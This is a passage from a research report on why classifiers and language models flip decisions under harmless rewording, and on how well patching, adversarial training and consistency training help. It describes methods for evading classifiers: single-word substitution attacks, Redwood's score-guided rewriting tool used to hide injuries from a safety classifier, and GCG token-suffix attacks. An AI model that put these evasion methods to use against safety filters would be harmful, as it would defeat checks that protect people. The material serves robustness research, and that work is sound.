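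Neither measure accounts for meaning. Replacing "brilliant" with "terrible" in a film review should change the decision, but that change raises κ and lowers ρ. A perfect ρ would be a bad sign, because it would mean that changing a single word could never change the decision.

To look for genuine mistakes, Xu and colleagues also tested an attack that replaces one word with a powerful one and keeps only texts similar to the original. Its success rate against BERT was 82.7% on news and 93.5% on reviews. People who checked the altered texts thought 87% of the news articles and 93% of the reviews still deserved their original label. Most of the successful attacks therefore caused real errors, but in some cases BERT's new decision was reasonable.

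### What retraining achieved

Xu and colleagues then retrained the BERT classifier and DistilBERT, a smaller version of it, on texts in which they had replaced a word but kept the original label. They often chose replacements likely to cause a mistake. The table shows how often the one-word attack succeeded before and after retraining.

| Task | BERT before | BERT after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
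|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 82.7% | 33.7% | 89.9% | 43.1% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 93.5% | 61.8% | 73.2% | 73.4% |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 82.1% | 68.8% | 85.1% | 73.0% |
| Hate speech | 92.1% | 64.4% | 94.2% | 68.4% |

On average, the attack's success rate fell by 30.4 percentage points for BERT and 21.2 for DistilBERT. Accuracy on unaltered texts never fell by more than 1.3 points. The attack still worked on a third of the news articles in the best case, and on more than 60% of the texts in the other three tasks.

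DistilBERT didn't improve on the first set of film reviews, although its robustness (ρ) on unseen reviews rose from 72.7% to 79.6%. This can happen because ρ is an average over the whole vocabulary, while an attacker needs only one word that changes a review's classification. Even if 99% of 30,000 words can't do that, the attacker can still use any of the other 300.

The gains were also much larger on the classifier's training texts. For BERT on the same reviews, ρ rose from 86.4% to 99.8% on training texts but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on new ones. At 99.8%, almost no single word can change the decision on a training review, even one that reverses the review's meaning. BERT had apparently largely memorised the right answers for those reviews instead of learning which words to ignore.

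BERT and DistilBERT are also far smaller than current language models, and these versions used a classification layer and no written instruction, so their κ values are not estimates for a large prompted model.

### What happens inside larger models

In a larger model, the kind of rewording matters. *PSF-Med* compared paraphrases of questions about chest X-rays. Synonyms such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax" changed 6% to 8% of answers, and changes in sentence structure changed 10% to 15%. Kostić and colleagues found the opposite on exam questions, where synonyms did more damage than changes in grammar, so neither pattern holds for every task.

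The highest flip rates, 25% to 35%, came from "negation-adjacent" wording, which changes how a question frames the presence or absence of a finding, as when "Is there a pneumothorax?" becomes "Can a pneumothorax be identified?" A second breakdown in the same paper gives 39.4% for negation patterns. Some of these flips may be correct, because a few paraphrases that changed the question's meaning may have passed the study's check. The language model that did the checking rejected 93.3% of the paraphrases built on negation patterns, so this kind of rewording is hard to do without changing the question.

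The study then used a sparse autoencoder to look for a cause inside MedGemma-4B. This is a second network that converts the numbers at one stage of a model's processing into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. In 158 cases where a paraphrase flipped the answer, feature 3818 often changed sharply between the two wordings.

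To test whether this feature affected the answer, the researchers removed its change from the model's internal state for the paraphrase and let the model continue. This restored 44.8% of the lost margin on average and reversed 23 of the 158 flips. Setting the feature to zero for all questions lowered the flip rate on one dataset from 15.6% to 10.8%, but accuracy also fell, from 78.2% to 76.9%. Feature 3818 is therefore part of the cause in this model, but most of the flips also have other causes.

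The feature's meaning is much less clear. *PSF-Med* interprets it as formality, because "Is there evidence of X?" activates it strongly while the casual "Does this show X?" leaves it between 0 and 50. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA*, the same two researchers report an activation of 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and 0 for the formal "Can you exclude pneumothorax?" They conclude that the feature separates questions about presence from questions about ruling something out. Neither interpretation explains the pleural effusion example, in which the feature jumped from 0 to 268 between two fairly formal questions about presence.

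*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) shows that the obvious internal explanation for a word's effect can be wrong. Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". When the object was "the keys", the model failed 93.3% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the other seven objects. A feature labelled "cryptographic keys" was active in almost all of these failures, which suggested that the model had confused two meanings of the word. But removing the feature did not improve accuracy, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%.

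Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, searched whole layers, the successive stages of a model's processing, instead of single features. Four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters rated their agreement with 239 political statements from 1 to 7. Four kinds of rewriting kept the meaning, such as changing "organizers should be able to request a vaccination certificate" to "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers should be able to request". Two others reversed the meaning, so the models' ratings should have reversed too.

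Rewrites that kept the meaning typically moved Gemma-3-4B's ratings by 0.6 to 1.2 points, depending on the construction, while random sampling moved them by at most about 0.4. Replacing "request" with "make a request for" had the smallest effect. The models made the most mistakes on reversed statements, where they often failed to move the rating to the other side of the scale. They can therefore respond too little to a change in meaning as well as too strongly to wording that doesn't matter.

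Huang and colleagues also used activation patching, a form of causal tracing. They ran a model on the original statement and saved its internal state at each layer, just before the answer. They then ran it on the rewritten statement, replaced the state at one layer with the saved one, and checked whether the original rating returned. Replacing the full output of a middle or late layer worked best.

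The problem may start before those layers. By that stage, the saved state may already contain most of the model's decision, so copying it across would restore the rating wherever the difference first arose. Huang and colleagues therefore describe these layers as places where replacing the state is sufficient to restore the answer, not as the origin of the change.

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) traced how different rewrites alter a model's internal state and found that the answer depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. The experiments did not identify one correction that would undo the effect of every rewrite, so there may be no single place in the model to intervene.

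### Shortcuts, ability or the training goal?

There are three main explanations for why harmless words change a classifier's score: the model learned shortcuts from its data, it isn't capable enough, or its training never required it to treat two wordings of the same meaning alike.

The idea of shortcuts comes from earlier work on images and text. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples exploit patterns that do predict the label. They made tiny changes to pictures that led a classifier to choose the wrong labels, then trained a new classifier on the changed pictures with those wrong labels. The new classifier still recognised many ordinary pictures correctly. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) used the term "shortcut learning" for reliance on cues that work in standard tests but fail under other conditions.

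If shortcuts are the main cause, the same words should change the decision on many texts, toward the label they are associated with in the training data, and breaking that association should help. The "online" example fits this explanation, and so does a result from Ravuru and Srivastava. When they rebalanced the training data so that the patterns they had found no longer predicted the label, accuracy rose by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a test designed to expose such shortcuts. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* found a related effect in models that answer exam questions, which lost some correct answers when the questions were paraphrased.

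But shortcuts in the data can only be part of the explanation. BERT and RoBERTa learned to rely on different patterns from the same sentence pairs. Almost every word in the vocabulary can also change the decision on some texts, so a short list of misleading words doesn't account for much of the problem.

If the cause is a lack of ability, larger models should change their answers less often. Yu and colleagues' results partly support this. With the heavier typing errors and missing accents, accuracy fell by 1.8 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.3 for the 14-billion-parameter version and 0.7 for the 32-billion one. But the average −log p for the correct answer, a measure of probability quality where higher is worse, rose by 0.018 for the 14-billion version and slightly more, 0.023, for the 32-billion one. The larger model's scores seem to have moved about as much, but fewer answers crossed the threshold,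 probably because they started further from it.

Larger models can also look stable for reasons unrelated to understanding. In Huang and colleagues' study, Gemma-3-12B flipped less than the 4-billion-parameter version, but the flip rate counts only statements on which a model took a clear side, and Gemma-3-12B did so on only slightly more than half. In one comparison in *PSF-Med*, MedGemma-27B flipped on 9.4% of questions and MedGemma-4B on 18.2%. But when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image, the larger model kept the same answer 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the smaller one, so some of the larger model's stability came from relying less on the X-ray.

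The third explanation concerns the goal of training. A classifier normally learns by minimising a sum such as

loss = −log p(y₁ | x₁) − log p(y₂ | x₂) − … − log p(yₙ | xₙ),

where xᵢ is a text and yᵢ its correct label. Each text is scored separately, and no term compares two wordings of the same content. Two models can therefore have the same loss on the training data while one flips far more often than the other. If this is the main cause, adding a term that rewards agreement between wordings should reduce flips even if the model becomes no more accurate.

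*Mechanistically Guided LoRA* trained MedGemma-4B for both agreement and accuracy, which lowered its flip rate on 158 questions from 14.6% to 4.4%, or from about 23 flips to 7. Accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. The model evidently became much more consistent without getting better at reading X-rays, which suggests that lack of ability was not the main cause of those flips. On X-rays from another hospital, the flip rate fell less, from 13.6% to 7.8%.

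This experiment can't show whether the flips come from the training goal or from shortcuts, because training a model to give the same answer to two wordings also makes it rely less on words that appear in only one of them. A clearer test would be to train the same model with and without the agreement term, then measure separately how often its decision flips when the changed word predicts a class in the training data and when it doesn't. If the term reduced both kinds of flips equally, weakening shortcuts could not be the main reason it works.

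## Why do the failures return after they are patched?

Failures return because a patch that corrects some decisions often makes others wrong, and even a patch without side effects leaves failures that nobody has found. In one test from 2026, a rewritten prompt for a legal classification task corrected 8 of 49 decisions but made 9 others wrong. Adding failures to the training data did less damage in the main experiments, but people who kept searching still found new failures.

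### How developers patch a classifier

Suppose a CV screen rejects an applicant who "led a team of six" because the job requires management experience. The employer can add a rule to the prompt that leading a team counts as management, or include this CV there as an example with the correct decision. A developer who can retrain the model can instead add the CV, correctly labelled, to the training data. Each of these changes also applies to every later applicant, including those the screen would already have judged correctly.

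*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 public software projects. Developers mostly added to prompts or modified existing text. They mentioned only 21.9% of the changes in the notes that accompany each software update, and some of those notes were as brief as "Tweak prompts". Some edits made a prompt contradict itself. As rules accumulate without a record, a later developer can easily delete or rephrase one without knowing which failure it was meant to prevent.

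### Repairs that break other decisions

A new rule becomes part of the input for every item, so it can change every score. Suppose an employer's screen passes applicants who score at least 0.50, and a new rule raises all scores by 0.05. Ten qualified applicants who would have scored just under 0.50 now pass, as the employer intended. If eight unqualified applicants would also have scored just under 0.50, they pass too. The rule has then changed eighteen decisions, but the screen makes only two more correct decisions than before.

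Real edits move different items by different amounts, but the results can look much like this. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 revise the prompts of two smaller models up to three times. One task was to decide whether evidence is hearsay under US law, which is roughly an out-of-court statement used to prove that what it asserts is true. GPT-5 saw the model's right and wrong answers on 25 working examples. The researchers used 25 separate validation examples to choose which revision to keep, then tested that version on 49 new cases.

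For GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 replaced the one-line task description with a six-step procedure. The table shows what the revised prompts did for both models.

| Model | Change on validation examples | Correct on new cases, before and after | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +12 points | 35, then 34 | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | +20 points | 35, then 36 | 7 | 6 |

A developer who looked only at the validation examples would have expected a large improvement. On new cases, accuracy barely changed, although more than a quarter of the results were different. The revised instructions were meant to alter the model's behaviour, so these changes are not flips under rewording, but they do show that an edit can affect many cases besides the ones that prompted it.

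Random variation probably explains only a small part of why the failures return. Mitra and Mahmud tested one model on a different task, following detailed instructions. Running the same prompt twice changed 1 of 42 results, while revising the prompt changed 10. They don't report repeating an unchanged prompt on the hearsay task, so the share due to random variation there is less certain.

Apart from those on the exam questions, nine of the 20 revisions that the study records broke more working examples than they repaired failing ones. GPT-5 had been given the correct answers to all these examples and instructions to protect the ones that the model already got right. From the second round, it also received a list of what its previous edit had repaired and broken. In a separate experiment on hearsay, this list lowered the number of working examples that changed per round from 5.2 to 3.1, but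 accuracy on new cases fell by more than five points with or without it.

Some revisions did much better. On a task that involved removing personal details from users' requests, GPT-4.1 Mini gained ten correct results and lost none. Across the 17 prompts that GPT-5 revised, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation examples and 5.2 points on new cases. About two-thirds of the average gain therefore carried over to new cases, even though the hearsay prompts gained almost nothing.

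Testing a patch on the cases that inspired it is misleading, as another hearsay experiment shows. When GPT-5 revised the prompt without seeing the test cases, the number of correct answers rose from 44 to 47 out of 64. When it could see them, the number rose to 61 (95.3%), but much of the second prompt's advantage probably came from details of the cases GPT-5 had seen.

A rule that helps with one task can hurt another. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added the same general rules to the prompts for several tasks. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the number of acceptable answers out of 30 rose from 4 to 22 when the model had to extract information in a strict format, but fell from 26 to 9 when it had to answer from supplied documents and cite them. Llama 3 8B improved slightly on both. These are small models and each test ran only once, but the difference between tasks matters for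 a screen that both extracts an applicant's experience and cites the relevant lines of the CV.

Adding instruction files to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, also fixes some failures and causes others. *The Regression Tax* (2026) counted 553 cases in which such files turned failure into success and 324 in which they did the opposite. In *Trace2Skill* (2026), one addition repaired 57 tasks and broke 21, while another repaired 26 and broke 46. The additions had not targeted the tasks they broke. *MedSkill-E²* (2026) reported a better result on medical tasks, with revised instructions repairing 39 for one model and breaking four. On screening clinical evidence, which is closer to classification, they repaired one and broke three.

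Some researchers patch the model's internal state instead of its prompt. *PatchBench* (2026) tested how several of these methods affect general ability and harmless cases similar to the repaired failure. With one method, Llama 8B lost only 0.07 points on MMLU, an exam of general ability, but 26.3 points on the harmless cases, so a general test would not have revealed the damage. For a CV screen, the equivalent precaution is to check a patch on applicants who resemble the one it was meant to help, including some who should still be rejected.

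### Tuning a prompt for stability

Making a prompt more accurate does not necessarily make it more stable. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues, 2026) studied three medical classification tasks, such as identifying which type of multiple sclerosis a doctor's note documents. A language model repeatedly revised the prompts for three other models. When it revised them for accuracy alone, the final prompts still had flip rates of 7% to 45% under paraphrasing.

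The researchers then included stability in the goal. With equal weights, the score of a prompt P amounts to

J(P) = 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × flip rate.

This lowered the flip rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and the average over all nine fell from about 21% to 13%. Accuracy fell in seven of the nine, and the average over all nine fell by 3.7 points.

The biggest improvement in stability came with the biggest loss of accuracy. When Llama-4 Maverick judged whether a patient's record supported a clinician's request, its flip rate fell from 30.9% to 3.6%, but its accuracy fell from 63.3% to 52.7%. On a yes-or-no question, 52.7% is little better than guessing if both answers are equally common, so the model may have become more stable partly by giving the same answer more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost less accuracy when it judged whether responses were correct. Its flip rate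 fell from 8.9% to 1.8%, and its accuracy fell from 68.0% to 65.3%.

Each experiment used only 50 examples and three paraphrases of each prompt, so small differences could be due to chance. The flip rates also measure only the effect of rewording the instruction. An employer can keep the instruction fixed but has no control over how applicants word their CVs.

### How far does a patch carry?

A text has far more possible wordings than anyone can test. Suppose a CV contains 20 words that a writer could replace without changing the meaning, with three options for each, counting the original. The number of versions is

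3^20 = 3,486,784,401,

or about 3.5 billion. A developer who tested a million of them would have covered about 0.03%. This count leaves out reordered sentences and changes in grammar, and every other CV has its own set of versions.

Patching could still work despite the number of possible versions, because training on some wordings also changes how a model treats others. In an idealised classifier, each replacement word would shift the log-odds by a fixed amount, whatever the rest of the text contained. The 20 words have two alternatives each, so 40 shifts would determine the scores of all 3.5 billion versions. Training that reduced those shifts to zero would protect every version, including those nobody had tested.

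In real models, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so a synonym that is harmless in one sentence can change the decision in another. A patch usually works for some untested wordings but not others, and only further tests can show how many it misses.

Random tests are poor at finding rare failures. If one version in 100,000 still fails, about 35,000 of the 3.5 billion versions will fail, but a random sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing none of them. A search that uses the classifier's score has a better chance of finding one. It can try all 40 single replacements, keep the one that moves the score furthest towards a mistake, try the 38 that remain for the other words, and so on. Even if it continues until it has replaced every word, it needs only 40 + 38 + … + 2 = 420 tests, though it may miss some failures.

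In the experiments with BERT and single-word replacements, retraining generalised only partly, and the attack still succeeded on between a third and two-thirds of texts. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) found a similar gap when AI agents' instructions changed over time. Replaying the exact past cases protected those cases well, but the pass rate was 26.2 points lower on hidden tests that paraphrased them. With tests that checked general properties of the result, the gap was only 5.8 points.

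### The injury classifier

The most detailed history of an attempt to train failures out of a text classifier comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested whether adversarial training could make failures extremely rare, as practice for AI systems in which a single mistake might be catastrophic. They chose a task that people could easily judge. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a classifier had to reject it if it introduced an injury to any character.

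The classifier was a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a 304-million-parameter language model similar to BERT. The team first trained it on 166,210 labelled excerpts, which combined passages of fan fiction with sentences written by a language model. They then ran three rounds of adversarial training. After each round, they trained a new classifier on the excerpts collected so far, removing some of the original ones to keep the total the same.

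In the first round, contractors wrote their own stories on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a story if they thought it contained an injury but the classifier put the probability of an injury below 5%. This added 1,492 training examples. Other people then labelled these stories and found an injury in only 46% of them.

In the second round, GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' stories, and the team kept the versions that the classifier still accepted as harmless. This produced another 12,514 training examples with little effort, but labellers found an injury in only 21% of them, so the classifier had correctly accepted most of them. Some of the original stories had contained no injury, and some paraphrases may have removed one.

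For the third round, the team built a tool to help the contractors rewrite stories that already contained an injury. It highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, ranked by how much they lowered the score. The contractors had to choose replacements that kept the injury in the story but stopped the classifier from detecting it. This round added 4,904 training examples, and labellers found an injury in 62% of them.

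The team measured the effect of all three rounds by timing how long contractors took to find a failure in the original classifier and in the final one.

| | Original classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training therefore made the classifier about twice as hard to fool. The estimate for the final classifier without the tool is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes. With or without the tool, a contractor could still expect to find a failure in less than an hour.

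Performance on ordinary stories did not change. In a fresh set of 100,033 excerpts, 2,447 contained an injury, and both the original and the final classifier missed two of them. The team had set a low threshold, rejecting any story with an estimated injury probability above about 0.18%, so both classifiers also rejected about a quarter of the harmless excerpts. The original classifier missed so few injuries that this test could hardly have shown an improvement.

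Most of the failures that remained after retraining had probably existed before it. Ziegler and colleagues tested each version of the classifier on the stories that had fooled the other versions. The final version caught most of the stories that had fooled earlier versions, but the earlier versions missed nearly all the stories that had fooled the final one. If retraining had created new weaknesses, the earlier versions should have caught many of those stories. With the hearsay prompts, by contrast, the edits broke decisions that had been correct.

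### What the Redwood team concluded later

After publication, the team found that the classifier could still miss obvious injuries. One researcher searched with the rewriting tool for about 40 minutes and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, followed by unrelated words about patrol vehicles. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury, low enough to pass. The team also acknowledged that its first announcement of the results was too positive.

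The classifier had not properly learned its adversarial examples. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it would have accepted more than 99% of the rewritten stories set aside for validation, although labellers had found an injury in most of them. The protection in the main results therefore depended heavily on the very low threshold. The team thought the model was too small to learn much from so few adversarial examples.

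The team also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise signs of the attack instead of injuries. For example, rewritten stories might contain unusual word choices, and a classifier could become more likely to flag any story with such words. It would then catch more of the rewritten stories without getting better at detecting injuries in general, including those hidden by a different method. The measured doubling can't rule this out, because the contractors who tested the final classifier used much the same methods as those who had supplied its training data.

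In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview by Filan, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". He thought the classifier had improved against the attacks it was trained on, but probably not much against others. The contractors had relied on a handful of strategies, and most of their later examples were borderline cases, such as an injury that the story only implied. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting the third set of examples. More frequent updates would have blocked a successful strategy sooner and forced the contractors to look for another. For these reasons, the team did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training can't work.

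One objection is that the exploding-eyes example is weak evidence about better models. A reader gave it to GPT-3, which was much larger than the Redwood classifier. GPT-3 missed the violence when asked about it directly, but found it when instructed to go through the text step by step. A current model would probably classify the example correctly.

But the researcher had built that sentence by searching for weaknesses in one particular classifier, so unsurprisingly another model could handle it. Testing a newer model on old failures can show that those are gone, but not how many others it has. To find out whether the newer model is more robust, someone has to run a new search against it and record how long it takes to find a failure.

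Replacing a model with a newer one can also turn correct decisions into wrong ones, even if average performance improves. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies this problem. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study of toxicity detection by Ma, Yang and Kästner, in which 10.9% of individual predictions got worse after updates to hosted models. In 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved, some correct predictions became wrong. An employer who changes models therefore needs to repeat the tests on individual CVs.

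The Redwood project also tested more than rewording. The contractors could write entirely new stories, and their rewrites could change the events as long as someone was still injured. Any missed injury counted as a failure, whether or not the classifier had recognised the same injury in other words. Finding a pure rewording that flips a decision could take more or less time than finding one of these failures.

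### Are larger models harder to attack?

The Redwood classifier was small, so a larger one might learn more from the same examples. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. They fine-tuned the models as classifiers for up to six tasks, including recognising spam, deciding whether a film review is positive, and checking whether two passwords match.

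Their attacks left the original text unchanged and added a short string of tokens, normally at the end. The strongest attack, GCG, starts with ten arbitrary tokens and uses the model's internal numbers to find the replacements most likely to cause a mistake. It tests some of these, keeps the best, and repeats. The added string did not change the correct answer. Where the design of the task did not guarantee this, the researchers confirmed it by checking a sample of texts.

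Size alone did not reliably protect a model. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time, but the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference in comparing the lengths of two words. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones did better on film reviews but not on spam.

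Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of pooled and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of protection, but each example took more computing power to process, so their training used more overall.

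An attacker can also spend more computing power, by letting the search run longer. To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much computing power A an attacker needed for a 2% success rate after the defender had spent an amount D on adversarial training. For a given model size, the relationship was roughly

A = c × D^k,

where c and k are constants and k was less than 1 at every size tested. If k were 0.8, for example, doubling the defender's spending would multiply the attacker's cost by 2^0.8, or about 1.74. An attacker who also doubled their spending would then succeed more often than before.

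Larger models took more compute to attack for the same amount of compute used on defence. If this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates from models with at most about 12 billion parameters and assumes that the attacker keeps using the same kind of attack.

Changing the attack could remove most of the benefit of adversarial training. Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that adds 25 tokens at the end of the text. But when GCG inserted a string nine-tenths of the way through, the larger models kept most of their protection and the smaller ones kept less. When the string came at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably protected. This last test ran only once per model because of its cost, but it suggests that the models' defence depended partly on where the string appeared.

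These success rates don't apply directly to CVs, because an applicant who rewrites a sentence isn't adding a string of tokens chosen by a program and would rarely have access to the model's internal numbers. But the rates do show why a patch needs testing on kinds of change that were not in its training data.

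## Can a model be trained to ignore wording?

Training can make a model's answers depend less on wording, but in the main experiments much of the dependence remained. In one, fine-tuning raised the share of factual questions a model answered correctly in every wording tested, from 6% to 17%. Of the questions it could answer in at least one wording, it still got about half wrong in another.

The most direct approach is consistency training, which rewards a model for giving matching answers to different wordings of the same input. Adversarial training, which the Redwood project used, instead trains a model on the correct answers to inputs it is known to get wrong.

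### Rewarding agreement

Ordinary training scores each text separately, so nothing in its goal links the answers to two wordings of the same CV. Pres and colleagues argue that this gap lies behind several failures of language models, including their sensitivity to paraphrasing and their habit of agreeing with the user. More data might close the gap, but developers have already used much of the text available, and the failures persist. Pres and colleagues therefore propose adding a second term to the goal. In simple form, training should maximise

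task performance + λ × agreement.

Task performance is the ordinary goal, such as a high log-probability for the correct label. Agreement is the average score over pairs of related inputs, where a pair scores 0 if the two answers match and −1 if they don't. The number λ (lambda) sets how much agreement counts, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Someone must decide which inputs are related. For paraphrases, Pres and colleagues suggest using a language model to check whether two prompts mean the same thing.

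Suppose a qualified applicant's CV has two versions, one saying "managed six people" and the other "led a team of six". A screen outputs "shortlist" with probability 0.9 for the first and 0.4 for the second. If it draws each output at random with these probabilities, the outputs will differ 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), so the agreement term is −0.58. The table compares this screen with two others, using λ = 0.5.

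| Probability of "shortlist" for the two versions | Task performance | Agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | −1.02 | −0.58 | −1.31 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.30 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | −4.61 | −0.18 | −4.70 |

The agreement term is the same for the last two screens, although one usually shortlists the applicant and the other usually rejects them. Only the task term, which needs the correct label, distinguishes the two screens. The agreement term also improves as both probabilities move towards 0 or 1, whether or not the answer is right, because a model that is certain gives the same answer every time.

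Pres and colleagues argue for their proposal but don't test it, so the evidence has to come from other studies. One such study trained the medical model MedGemma-4B for both agreement and accuracy, which made it flip less often.

### Learning from the majority answer

Correct labels are expensive, so Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, tried to train models without them. They used 11 classification datasets, with tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or choosing the right ending for a story. Each dataset had 4 to 15 instruction templates.

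The model answers each item under every template. If more than half of the answers match, the majority answer becomes the training label for all the templates; otherwise, the item is left out of training. A second loss term pulls the other templates' probabilities towards those of the templates that gave the majority answer most confidently.

The researchers measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen templates give the same label. They compared their method with the untrained model and with swarm distillation, an earlier method that pulls all the templates, including the poor ones, towards their average. The table shows averages over the 11 datasets for Qwen2.5-3B. The F1 score measures accuracy, counting both missed items and false alarms.

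| Training | Agreement | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 47.5 |
| Swarm distillation | 66.5% | 48.9 |
| Majority label only | 78.5% | 55.9 |
| Full method | 78.5% | 56.5 |

The second term added little to the improvement from the majority label. After training, the model still gave different answers under two templates for more than a fifth of the items. A second model, Llama-3.2-3B, gained 14.2 points in agreement and 8.0 in F1.

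Hejabi and colleagues also tested whether the improvement carried over to new templates and datasets. On four datasets, they trained on some of the templates and tested on the others, and agreement generally rose on the unseen templates too. They also trained on one dataset and tested on a different one. Agreement rose in 64 of 80 combinations, and the average change across all 80 was a gain of 7.5 points. This average may somewhat overstate the benefit, because they did not train on the three datasets where the method had worked worst.

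All the templates were ordinary instructions, and the wording of the items never changed. The researchers did not test typing errors or search for failures in the trained models. An employer could use this method to make a CV screen less sensitive to the wording of its instruction, but the study doesn't show whether it would help when CVs are worded differently.

### Teaching a model to restate the question

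In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained models to restate a multiple-choice question before choosing an option, paraphrase it, and check that the same option was still correct.

Choi took questions from four existing tests and had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each write a paraphrase of every question. Llama-3.1-8B then answered all three versions with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept a question only if Llama got one or two of the three versions right in every order. The benchmark therefore consists of questions on which Llama was unstable.

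For each question, Choi calculated the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings, then averaged these deviations over all questions. The paper reports this average as a logarithm, but the table gives it in percentage points. A lower average spread means more stable answers.

| Model and subject | Spread before | Spread after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
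| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 22.0 | 16.2 | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 26.4 | 20.1 | 73.8% | 68.5% |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 15.8 | 13.8 | 69.7% | 73.5% |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 15.1 | 16.3 | 34.4% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 13.9 | 13.2 | 80.2% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 4.5 | 3.5 | 94.2% | 95.1% |

The spread fell in five of the six cases, mostly modestly. Llama became more stable at maths but lost accuracy, while Mistral became more accurate but less stable.

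Some of the improvement may not come from training. During the test, as in training, the fine-tuned models received the instruction to restate and check the question, while the original models received an ordinary instruction. Giving the original models the same instruction would have separated the effect of training from the effect of the instruction. Llama's larger gains may also be partly due to the choice of questions, because Choi had selected ones on which Llama happened to be inconsistent. Almost any change to the model would probably make it look more stable on those questions.

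The test questions were new to the fine-tuned models, but the same two paraphrasing models generated the paraphrases for both training and testing. The results therefore don't show how the fine-tuned models would handle a different style of rewording.

### Training on paraphrases that cause mistakes

*Hallucination-R1* searches for failures and then trains on what it finds. The researchers first trained a small language model, based on Qwen2.5-3B, to write difficult paraphrases of factual questions. A paraphrase earned no reward if another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged that it changed the meaning. Otherwise, the reward was higher for paraphrases that differed from one another and caused a question-answering model to make a mistake.

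The trained paraphraser also caused errors in models it had not been trained against. *Hallucination-R1* reports results for GPT-5 on SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions. Of the questions GPT-5 had answered correctly, it failed on 9.9% when given a single paraphrase, and on 26.0% when given five paraphrases and counted as failing if it got any of them wrong. A language model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. The paraphraser may have learned to write paraphrases that pass this check despite changing the meaning, so some of the failures may be spurious.

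The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on paraphrases of SimpleQuestions. They tested it with up to eight paraphrases per question from each of four models, including three that had not written any training data. They also tested it on PopQA, another set of factual questions. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly in every wording and the share it answered correctly in at least one, before and after fine-tuning.

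| Questions and source of the test paraphrases | Right in every wording | Right in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions, trained paraphraser | 6.1%, then 16.9% | 38.3%, then 35.4% |
| SimpleQuestions, DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7%, then 18.3% | 42.0%, then 36.0% |
| PopQA, trained paraphraser | 3.8%, then 8.1% | 24.3%, then 23.0% |
| PopQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 6.1%, then 10.6% | 26.5%, then 24.5% |

The model became more stable with every source of paraphrases and on both sets of questions, so it had learned more than the style of its training data. But many answers still depended on the wording. In the first row, the model still got 18.5% of questions right in some wordings and wrong in others, down from 32.3%.

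The figures in the last column fall because the original model could answer some questions only in a favourable wording, and after fine-tuning it could no longer answer them in any wording tested. The researchers describe this training experiment as preliminary.

### Do these results show a fix?

None of the three studies tested new kinds of rewording or searched for failures in the trained model, so none could show a fix.

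| Study | New wordings | New kinds of rewording | New tasks | New search against the trained model |
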